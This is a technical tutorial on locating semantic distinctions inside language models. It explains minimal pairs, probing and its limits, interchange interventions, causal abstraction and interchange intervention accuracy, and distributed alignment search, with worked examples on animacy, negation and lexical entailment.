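# Locating linguistic meaning in neural networks with interchange interventions, with and without labelled categories

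## What it means to find where a model represents a meaning

A language model is a neural network that uses the words so far to compute a probability for every word that could come next. These probabilities depend on what the words so far mean. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) give a simple example in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. After "The bridge was inspected by the", the next word is likely to refer to a person, such as "engineer", while after "The bridge was flooded by the", it is likely to refer to something lifeless, such as "storm". A model that gets both right must represent the two sentences differently in its internal activity, and that difference must affect its output. Locating a meaning means finding where in the network this difference is. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what networks do from their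 internal computations.

### The parts of the network

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many experiments, has 12 layers and $d = 768$.

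Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. Attention brings in information from other positions (in these models, only earlier ones). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

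Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at layer 20 equals the original token vector plus everything the 20 layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Information that layer 3 added may still be present at layer 20, whether or not any later computation uses it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities, which are the behaviour that experimenters observe.

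An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer and position while it processes a particular input. A *site* is the location of that vector, given by layer, component and position. The activation at a given site changes from sentence to sentence.

A *direction* is a vector $v$ of length one in the same $d$-dimensional space. The product $v \cdot h$ is a single number that measures how much of the activation $h$ lies along $v$. If animate nouns gave large values and inanimate nouns small ones, the direction would separate them. Several directions together span a *subspace*, and a two-dimensional subspace gives two numbers computed from the 768. Researchers look for directions because single units are often hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues explain that one neuron frequently responds to several unrelated concepts. Here, *region* means a set of units or a subspace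 at some site that has been proposed to carry a distinction.

### Semantic distinctions and minimal pairs

A *semantic distinction* is a difference in meaning between expressions that can change how a sentence continues or what follows from it. For example, the difference between animate nouns like "engineer" and inanimate nouns like "storm" affects how a sentence continues. The difference between "rose" and "flower" affects what follows, because if Ann picked a rose, she picked a flower, but if she picked a flower, it may have been a tulip. The word "and" also has two uses, and *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) studies a pair of sentences that shows the difference. "I know what she looked down and saw" can end there, while "I know what she drank whiskey and played" sounds wrong.

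To study a distinction, experimenters write minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in that distinction and in as little else as possible. Language-model researchers first used the method to study grammar. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces its systematic use in language-model research to a 2018 paper by Marvin and Linzen, and describes how BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark, scaled it up to 67,000 pairs.

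Researchers compare sentences in pairs because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, model it as depending on both how likely anyone is to express the sentence's message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom mention more than one moon. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message removes most of the message's influence on probability. To study meaning, the experimenter instead varies the message and holds grammar, length and most of the words fixed.

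The control is never complete, because changing a meaning usually requires changing a word. Punzo and colleagues pair "The victim was examined by the" with "The victim was blinded by the", whose verbs differ in far more than the kind of agent they call for. A single pair therefore cannot separate the effect of animacy from that of the particular verbs. Many pairs that share only the animacy contrast can separate them better. Punzo and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs from one template and kept those that passed a plausibility filter and fitted the models' tokens.

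Two details of their design recur in this kind of work. First, the paired sentences have to differ before the word being predicted. BLiMP's "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture" differ only in the last word, so the network's internal states are identical up to that word. Second, the score should not depend on one word. "The ship was maneuvered by the" makes "captain" more likely than "lawyer", though both are people. Punzo and colleagues therefore averaged the logits of at least 400 person nouns and subtracted the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They counted a pair as correct if the result was positive for the "examined" sentence and negative for the "blinded" one.

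Four models, including GPT-2 Small, scored between 45% and 50% on that test, where chance is 25%. The search for an internal mechanism then used only the pairs that each model got right. This is common practice, but it means the results describe only how the models draw the distinction when they do so correctly, and leave about half of the pairs unexplained.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

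Information about a distinction is *present* in an activation if someone could tell from that vector alone which side of the distinction the input fell on. The model *uses* the information if its output depends on it. Dependence is an idea from the philosophy of science, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a standard formulation: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else in the system stays fixed.

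They use a pond to illustrate the difference between a system containing information and using it. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into the pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

The usual tool for networks is the *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The experimenter runs many sentences through the model, records the activation at one site for each, labels each sentence with the property (e.g. animate or inanimate), and fits the probe to part of the data. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters. A more flexible probe is a small neural network. If the probe predicts the labels of held-out sentences, the property can be recovered from the activation.

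A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information, for two reasons. One is that the probe may have simply memorised the label for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well probes could predict meaningless labels. They first trained probes on ELMo, a language model from just before transformers became dominant, to sort words into 45 part-of-speech categories, such as singular noun. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and trained the same probes to predict those tags. No linguistic pattern connects the words that share a random tag, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

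| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe did almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, it did slightly better on arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity and recommend probes with high selectivity.

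Others have disputed how much the random labels measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they make an unnatural task, because a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops sharply when the activations come from an untrained network, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Both objections are reasons to doubt that selectivity is a precise measurement, but a flexible probe's high accuracy still doesn't show that the network itself has formed the category.

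The other reason, which would remain even with a perfect probe, is that a model's activations can contain information that its output doesn't reflect. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's activations while the model was producing a false one.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured both presence and use for relations like rose to flower. For each parent category, they extracted a direction from the activations of its members. They scored presence by how often the direction that best matched a new member was its parent's. To score use, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris", added the direction for Germany, and checked whether Germany became the more probable answer. For categories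 of organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 on presence and 0.65 on use, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12.

That low figure is evidence that Qwen3 14B does not use those particular directions to reach the answer, or perhaps that this way of intervening on them is ineffective. It does not show that the model ignores the category, because the experiment included only relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so it had some way of reaching the answer.

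Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a site does not matter. In the last layer, probes recovered the count from the activations at these positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

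Millière and Buckner describe three conditions that philosophers commonly set for representation. An activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong, as when the pattern for "animate" occurs on an inanimate noun. Probing can test only the first condition, and testing the other two requires intervention.

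### Sufficient, necessary, or the only one

"The model represents animacy in this region" can mean that the region is sufficient to change the behaviour, that the behaviour requires the region, or that no other region does the same job. A made-up network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose regions A and B each hold +1 for an animate context and −1 for an inanimate one, and the model predicts an animate noun whenever $3A + B$ is above zero.

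In a sentence with an inanimate context, the sum is −4. Copying in the value of A from a sentence with an animate context raises the sum to +2 and flips the prediction, so A is sufficient to change it. A is not necessary, because if we set A to zero in every sentence, B alone still gives the right sign. B therefore also carries the distinction, though copying B alone would not have revealed this, since −3 + 1 is still negative. If the model instead predicted an animate noun only when A and B were both positive, A would be necessary for that prediction, but copying A alone would not change the model's output.

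The copying step is called an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the model on one input, the base, while replacing part of its activation with the value from another input, the source. This tests sufficiency only in a modest sense, because the rest of the network still processes the base normally and supplies everything else the answer needs.

Necessity calls for removal. To erase what a probe has found along a direction $w$, the experimenter subtracts that component from the activation:

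$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the behaviour then gets worse, the model was probably relying on the information, though Barez and colleagues warn that erasure can damage neighbouring concepts or leave some of the information behind. If the behaviour survives, a copy of the information elsewhere may have supported it, as B did.

A successful swap or a damaging removal does not establish that a region is the only one that represents the meaning. Establishing that requires searching the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that affect refusal may still be undiscovered.

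In the animacy study, Punzo and colleagues ran separate tests on a set of connections between the network's components. This is a larger object than a subspace at one site, but the same logic applies. Copying the activity of the selected connections from the "examined" run into the "blinded" run recovered at least 85% of the difference in score. Qwen3 4B needed 1.74% of its connections for this, and the other three models needed between 7% and 13%. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections brought the recovered share below a tenth in all four models, so a small core was necessary. The researchers then deleted the connections they had found and searched again, but found no strong backup.

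Even so, they do not call the result *the* animacy circuit, and their own transfer test supports this caution. With new sentences and with names in place of common nouns, the full GPT-2 Small chose the correct side 86% of the time, while the connections found earlier did so 5% of the time. Other parts of the model must therefore handle animacy in the new sentences. A finding that connections are sufficient or necessary applies to the sentences and the measure used to test them.

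All of these methods require someone who already knows the distinction. A probe needs labels, and the author of a minimal pair must know what should differ. To test a proposed region for a distinction that has a name, researchers must decide which swaps to make, what each should do to the output, and how to rule out a success that happens for the wrong reason. But a linguist who had never noticed the two uses of "and" could not write the pairs that separate them, and Barez and colleagues point out that a network's concepts need not match any category that people can readily name. It is harder to find the regions that carry distinctions nobody has described.

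## Swapping activations and testing a causal hypothesis

To learn from a swap, an experimenter needs to predict beforehand how it will affect the network's answer. A claim such as "layer 6 has something to do with negation" is too vague to predict this. Researchers therefore write their hypothesis as a small causal model, make the same swap in that model and in the network, and compare the two answers.

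### Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

A *causal model* consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, provides an example. "The boy saw an animal" follows from "The boy saw a dog", but not the other way round. Negation reverses this, so "The boy did not see a dog" follows from "The boy did not see an animal". The converse fails because a boy who did not see a dog may still have seen a cat.

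For pairs like these, two facts settle the answer, and each becomes a variable in the high-level model:

- $R$, the noun relation, is *narrower* if the first sentence has the narrower noun (dog, then animal) and *broader* if it has the broader one (animal, then dog).
- $N$, negation, is *yes* if the sentences contain "not" and *no* otherwise.

The output $O$ depends on both:

$$O = \begin{cases} \text{follows} & \text{if } R = \text{narrower and } N = \text{no, or } R = \text{broader and } N = \text{yes} \\ \text{does not follow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

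This model adapts an algorithm from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. In that 2020 paper, Geiger, Richardson and Potts looked for the algorithm inside BERT, an early transformer from Google. Their algorithm stores only the noun relation in a variable and checks directly for "not".

An *intervention* on a causal model replaces the rule for a variable with a chosen value and leaves every other rule in place. In the inference from "She is not holding a rose" to "She is not holding a flower", $R$ is *narrower* and $N$ is *yes*, so the conclusion does not follow (she may be holding a tulip). If we set $R$ to *broader*, $N$ stays *yes* and the output changes to "follows".

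A neural network is also a causal model, though a very large one. Its units are the variables, and its weights supply the rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every one of these variables exactly, which they can't do when studying weather, brains or economies. Researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but they lack a simpler description that is still true of it.

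An *alignment* pairs each high-level variable in the simple description with a region of the network. For example, an experimenter might pair $R$ with the activation at the second noun after layer 6, and $N$ with the activation at the word "not" after the same layer. Most of the network's units belong to neither region and are not part of the alignment.

### Making the swap

In an *interchange intervention*, the forced value comes from the source. Suppose the base is the rose inference, and the source is the inference from "The boy saw an animal" to "The boy saw a dog". Neither conclusion follows. To test whether a site carries $R$, the experimenter does the following:

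1. Run the network on the source and store the activation at the site.
2. Run the network on the base as far as that site.
3. Overwrite the activation there with the stored one.
4. Let the network finish. The remaining layers now work from a mixture, with the source's activation at the site and the base's activations everywhere else.
5. Read the output.

The experimenter then makes the matching swap in the high-level model. $R$ takes the source's value, *broader*, while $N$ keeps the base's value, *yes*, so the model outputs "follows". It is as if the base had gone from "She is not holding a flower" to "She is not holding a rose". If the network also outputs "follows", the swap succeeds.

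The high-level model has no variable that records which nouns appear, so any source that goes from a broader noun to a narrower one should have the same effect on the rose inference, whether it is about animals, vehicles or furniture. A source that goes from a narrower noun to a broader one should leave the answer unchanged, even though its activation differs from the base's in many other ways.

An experimenter can also copy values from several sources at once. Copying $R$ from one source and $N$ from another tests whether the two regions combine as the formula for $O$ requires.

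### Choosing pairs that rule out other explanations

The rose and animal inferences make a useful pair because neither input gives the predicted answer, "follows", by itself. The network would answer "does not follow" if the site had no effect on the output, since it would keep the base's answer, and also if the site carried the source's final answer.

A less informative source would be the inference from "The boy did not see an animal" to "The boy did not see a dog". This conclusion does follow, and the hypothesis again predicts "follows" when the source's noun relation is swapped into the rose inference. A success would show that the site matters, but the site might be carrying the source's answer rather than its noun relation. Such sites are easy to find, because if the network reads its output from one position, overwriting the activation there after the last layer always produces the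 source's answer, however the network computed it.

Even the rose and animal pair leaves open one alternative, that the site carries only $N$. The source contains no negation, so the swap would then turn the base into an inference from "She is holding a rose" to "She is holding a flower", which also follows. The table gives the expected answer to the rose inference after a swap from each of four sources, depending on what the site carries. "Yes" means the conclusion follows.

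| Source | Source's own answer | Site carries noun relation | Site carries negation | Site carries finished answer | Site has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy did not see a dog", so "The boy did not see an animal" | no | no | no | no | no |
| "The boy saw a dog", so "The boy saw an animal" | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| "The boy did not see an animal", so "The boy did not see a dog" | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
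| "The boy saw an animal", so "The boy saw a dog" | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The first source does not distinguish between any of the explanations. Each of the others distinguishes the noun relation from all but one of its rivals, and any two of them together distinguish all four explanations. The second source also tests whether swapped-in activations simply disrupt the network and flip its answer regardless of their content. If the site carries the noun relation, swapping in activations from the second source should not change the answer.

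A single swap can test a causal hypothesis when the network has many possible outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, perhaps by first adding $x + y$ and then adding $z$. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6 and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 15. If a site carries $x + y$, replacing its base activation with its source activation should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A site with no effect would leave the output at 6, a site with the finished answer would give 15, and a site that carried only $z$ would give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. The network has 28 possible outputs, so it is unlikely to reach 12 by chance.

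### The formal condition

If a high-level model correctly describes a network, intervening on the network and translating the outcome into high-level terms should give the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level model. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the network when the two procedures always give the same result.

To state this, let $\tau$ be a function that translates a complete state of the network into values for the high-level variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the state that the network reaches under an intervention $i$, which includes the choice of input, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ for the state that the high-level model reaches under the translated intervention. The condition is

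$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every permitted intervention } i.$$

In the example, $i$ gives the network the rose inference and overwrites the site for $R$ with the source's activation. On the left-hand side, the network runs to the end and $\tau$ reads off the values of $R$, $N$ and $O$. On the right-hand side, $\omega$ maps this overwrite to "set $R$ to *broader*", and the high-level model gives *broader*, *yes* and "follows". The condition requires the left-hand side to give the same three values.

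The function $\tau$ must map a vector of several hundred numbers to a value such as *broader*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build this part of $\tau$ from the inputs. It maps the vector that each input produces at the site to the value of $R$ on that input, and it is undefined for vectors that no input produces. Interchange interventions fit this scheme because they insert only vectors that some real input has produced. The construction fails if two inputs produce the same vector but differ in $R$, in which case the site cannot carry $R$.

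#### Exact transformation

The condition goes back to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, who called a high-level model that meets it an *exact transformation* of the low-level one. They use cholesterol to show how a model can fail the condition. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but the total combines LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect.

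A badly chosen linguistic variable fails for the same reason. Suppose a high-level model had a variable for whether one noun is broader than the other, but not which. Setting this variable to "related" would have no definite effect on the answer, because the inferences from rose to flower and from flower to rose both have that value but have different answers.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy when few interventions are permitted. In one of their examples, $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in the first model, and the two variables are independent in the second. If the only permitted interventions on the second model set both variables to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other, and no permitted intervention reveals the difference between them. An experimenter who tests a network with a narrow set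 of swaps likewise risks missing a difference between the network's causal structure and the hypothesized one.

#### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in several steps. They required the translation of interventions to follow from the translation of states, so that nobody can choose $\omega$ just to make the equation hold. A stronger version also requires every possible high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart. The strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, adds that each high-level variable must have its own group of low-level variables. These groups cannot overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none.

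Interchange experiments usually aim at constructive abstraction because it gives $R$ and $N$ separate regions of the network, which lets us say where each is located. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction and as particularly useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, in which the high-level variables do not correspond to separate groups of low-level ones.

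The requirement of separate groups is hard to meet in networks, where two variables may occupy different directions in the same 768 numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to cover this case by first rewriting the activation in new coordinates, for instance by rotating it, and then grouping those coordinates. Methods that learn subspaces depend on this extension.

Constructive abstraction allows the network to be more densely connected than the high-level model. In the addition example, the site that carries $x + y$ may receive input from $z$ and even correlate with it. The abstraction can still hold, provided that overwriting the site affects the output only through $x + y$. Similarly, the hypothesis could still be true if a probe recovered negation from the site for $R$.

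#### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks make mistakes, so the equation rarely holds without exception. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that most scientific models are also only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still useful for predicting and controlling them. An approximate abstraction therefore needs a measure of how much the two sides of the equation differ.

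Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern take the largest difference over all permitted interventions, which gives a guarantee about the worst case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the researcher choose a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the results. An average is easier to estimate from a sample of swaps, but it can be good even when the hypothesis fails completely on some kinds of input.

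### Interchange intervention accuracy

The most common score of this kind is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If $P$ is the set of tested pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$, and $A$ is the region paired with $R$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\, \mathcal{L}_{A \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{R \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big].$$

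The subscript $A \leftarrow s$ means that region $A$ takes the value it has on $s$. The two sides here stand only for the final outputs, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. When every base is its own source, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. IIA is a stricter test when the sources differ from the bases. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can solve a task perfectly and still have imperfect IIA, because it reaches the right answers differently from the high-level model.

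Suppose an experimenter runs 400 swaps at one site, with 100 pairs of each kind from the earlier table. These numbers are invented:

| How the source differs from the base | Predicted effect | Swaps | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, same negation | no change | 100 | 99 |
| Only negation differs | no change | 100 | 88 |
| Only the relation differs | answer flips | 100 | 90 |
| Both differ | answer flips | 100 | 63 |
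| All | | 400 | 340 |

The IIA is 340/400, or 85%. Random guessing between the two answers would score 50% on average. With this even mixture, a site that had no effect would also score 50%, because it would match the prediction in the first two rows and fail in the others. A site that carried only negation or only the finished answer would score 50% too. The measured IIA is well above these baselines, although the last row suggests that something is wrong with the hypothesis.

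#### The effect of the mixture of pairs

The same site would have scored differently on a different set of pairs. With only pairs that agree in negation, the score would have been 189/200, or 94.5%. With only pairs that differ in both respects, it would have been 63%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how they chose the pairs and what a site that has no effect, or one that carries only the finished answer, would have scored on them.

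Random sampling does not solve this problem. In the example, a site that carries only the finished answer matches the prediction whenever the base and source agree in negation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts report that about 4% of the examples in MNLI, a widely used inference dataset, have negation in both sentences. If 4% of an experimenter's inferences contained negation, two inferences drawn at random would agree in negation 92% of the time. A site that carried only the finished answer would then match the prediction 92% of the time when tested as the location of the noun relation.

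A site with no effect can also score well if the high-level model usually predicts no change. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore concentrate on what they call impactful pairs, where the high-level model predicts a different output from the base's own. A site with no effect scores zero on these pairs. But when there are only two possible answers, a swap that disrupts the network and always flips its answer would score 100% on them. Experiments with two possible answers therefore need both impactful pairs and pairs where the model predicts no change, and it is best to report the two scores separately.

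Geiger, Lu and colleagues used only examples that the network had labelled correctly, as Punzo and colleagues did with their animacy pairs. Without this filter, a failed swap might reflect an error that the network would have made anyway.

### From tested pairs to an exact abstraction

A perfect IIA on the tested pairs does not prove that the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network, partly because there are so many possible pairs. Geiger, Richardson and Potts's dataset of 2,678 inferences already gives about 7 million ordered pairs, and there is no practical limit to the sentences a language model might receive. Testing a random sample can only bound the failure rate, and only for pairs like those sampled. For example, if 1% of all swaps would fail, a random sample of 300 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty.

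IIA also checks less than the formal condition requires, because it compares only final outputs, while the condition covers every high-level variable. A swap at the site for $R$ might disturb the region for $N$ and still produce the predicted answer. Testing only $R$ doesn't show where $N$ is, or whether the network would behave as predicted if both regions received new values. A high score can mislead in other ways too, some of which would remain even if every possible swap succeeded.

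A small enough system can be checked completely. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand for a task that takes four shapes as input. The correct output is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. The high-level model has one variable per pair, which records whether the two shapes match. With three possible shapes there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The researchers used code to confirm that the condition holds for every permitted intervention, so the abstraction is exact in this case.

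For trained networks, Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for parts of the data on which the abstraction holds without exception. They treated each input as a point in a graph and joined two inputs if the swap succeeded in both directions. They then searched for the largest clique, a set in which every input is joined to every other. Within a clique, every swap at the site gives the predicted output.

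Clique size can distinguish cases that IIA cannot. With 1,000 inputs and an IIA of 85%, the site might work for every pair drawn from 920 of the inputs and fail for every pair that includes one of the other 80, since 0.92 squared is about 0.85. Or the failures might be scattered at random over all the pairs, in which case the largest clique would probably contain no more than a few dozen inputs. Only the first case would support an exact claim about most of the data.

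A clique can also be large because the site has no effect. All the inputs with the same value of $R$ then form a clique, because the hypothesis predicts no change from any swap among them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore counted only cliques with at least one impactful pair. This excludes sites with no effect, but one such pair is a weak requirement for a clique of several hundred inputs.

### Related methods

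Many papers call the interchange intervention *activation patching*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms, though some researchers also use "activation patching" for other ways of altering an activation. One of these, *ablation*, replaces the activation with zeros, an average over many inputs, or noise. Ablation tests whether a site is necessary, but it doesn't show which values the site can take or what each does. *Causal mediation analysis* often uses the same swap as an interchange experiment, but uses it to measure how much of the change in output between two inputs passes through the site. It can therefore show that a site matters for the rose inference without a hypothesis about noun relations.

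*Causal scrubbing* uses a high-level model only to choose the replacements. When two inputs are equivalent under the hypothesis, the experimenter replaces activations from one with activations from the other. For connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, the experimenter uses activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. In the rose example, the experimenter would replace the activation for the noun relation with one from another narrower-to-broader pair and expect the same answer. Causal scrubbing never sets $R$ to a new value to see whether the answer changes as predicted, which is the central test in an interchange experiment.

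## Learning a subspace that carries a distinction

A researcher running an interchange experiment has to decide which part of the activation to copy. Copying the whole activation also transfers information unrelated to the hypothesis. Copying only a few units can miss the variable altogether, because networks often store a variable as a pattern across many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) addresses both problems by learning which directions in activation space to copy.

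### Why copying units can fail

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

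and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gets there, with a sum of 1.88.

Suppose $h_1$ carries the first input, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Under this hypothesis, copying $h_1$ from the source should have the same effect as changing the base to (1, 1), so the network should output "true". But copying $h_1$ raises it only from −0.34 to 0.60, while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

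Copying both units would give "true" for this pair, but it would fail with (1, 0) as the source. The predicted output is still "true", because the first input is 1 in the source and the second is 1 in the base. But copying both units also copies the source's second input, which is 0, so the network outputs "false".

Yet this network keeps its two inputs separate. Its hidden activation is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees. If we measure the activation along axes rotated by the same angle, the coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$ again, and copying the first coordinate always gives the predicted answer.

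Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. The activation at the end of a city's name can carry the city's country, language and continent. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one of these attributes without changing the others. Replacing the whole activation scored near the bottom on it.

### How DAS works

Let $h$ be an activation of $n$ numbers, and let $R$ be an $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix, whose rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying $h$ by $R$ gives the activation's coordinates along these axes, and multiplying the result by the transpose $R^\top$ restores $h$. To swap $k$ dimensions, DAS rotates the base and source activations with $R$, replaces the base's first $k$ coordinates with the source's, and rotates back to get a new vector $h'$. The network then finishes its computation from $h'$.

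If $D$ is a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the whole operation is

$$h' = R^\top \big( D R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - D) R\, h_{\text{base}} \big).$$

Writing $\Pi$ for $R^\top D R$ shortens this to

$$h' = \Pi h_{\text{source}} + (I - \Pi) h_{\text{base}}.$$

The matrix $\Pi$ is a projection that keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace and removes the rest. The new activation therefore matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it.

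Only the first $k$ rows of $R$ affect $\Pi$, so later versions of DAS learn just those rows. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-number activation, they learn 1,024 parameters instead of 262,144. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this reduced form with minimal pairs.

#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two units, and the direction $a = (0.6, 0.8)$ carries animacy. The base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (−3, 1). Their coordinates along $a$ are

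$$a \cdot h_{\text{base}} = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2, \qquad a \cdot h_{\text{source}} = 0.6 \times (-3) + 0.8 \times 1 = -1.$$

The swap has to change this coordinate from 2 to −1, so it moves the base by −3 along $a$:

$$h' = (2, 1) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, -1.4).$$

The projection formula gives the same result. Here $\Pi h_{\text{source}}$ is $-1 \times a$, or (−0.6, −0.8), and $(I - \Pi) h_{\text{base}}$ is $(2, 1) - 2a$, or (0.8, −0.6). They add up to (0.2, −1.4).

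Suppose the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), carries tense. The base's coordinate along it is −1 and the source's is 3. The new activation's coordinate is still −1, so the swap has changed animacy and left tense alone. Copying single units could not have done this. The second unit is 1 in both activations, so copying it changes nothing, and copying the first unit therefore turns the base into the complete source activation, including its tense.

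Unlike a swap of the whole activation, this one produces a vector that came from neither sentence, and perhaps no sentence would produce it.

#### Learning the rotation

DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation and improves it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks. For every training pair, the high-level model supplies the answer $y$ that the network should give after the swap. The loss is the cross-entropy

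$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(y_{b,s} \mid b, s\big),$$

where $p_R$ is the probability that the network assigns to the predicted answer when it processes base $b$ with the subspace copied from source $s$. The loss is low when the swaps make the predicted answers likely. IIA can't serve as the loss itself, because a small change in $R$ usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged.

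Training changes only $R$, not the network's weights or the high-level model. If the hypothesis has two variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates, and the experimenter can fill the two blocks with values from different source inputs.

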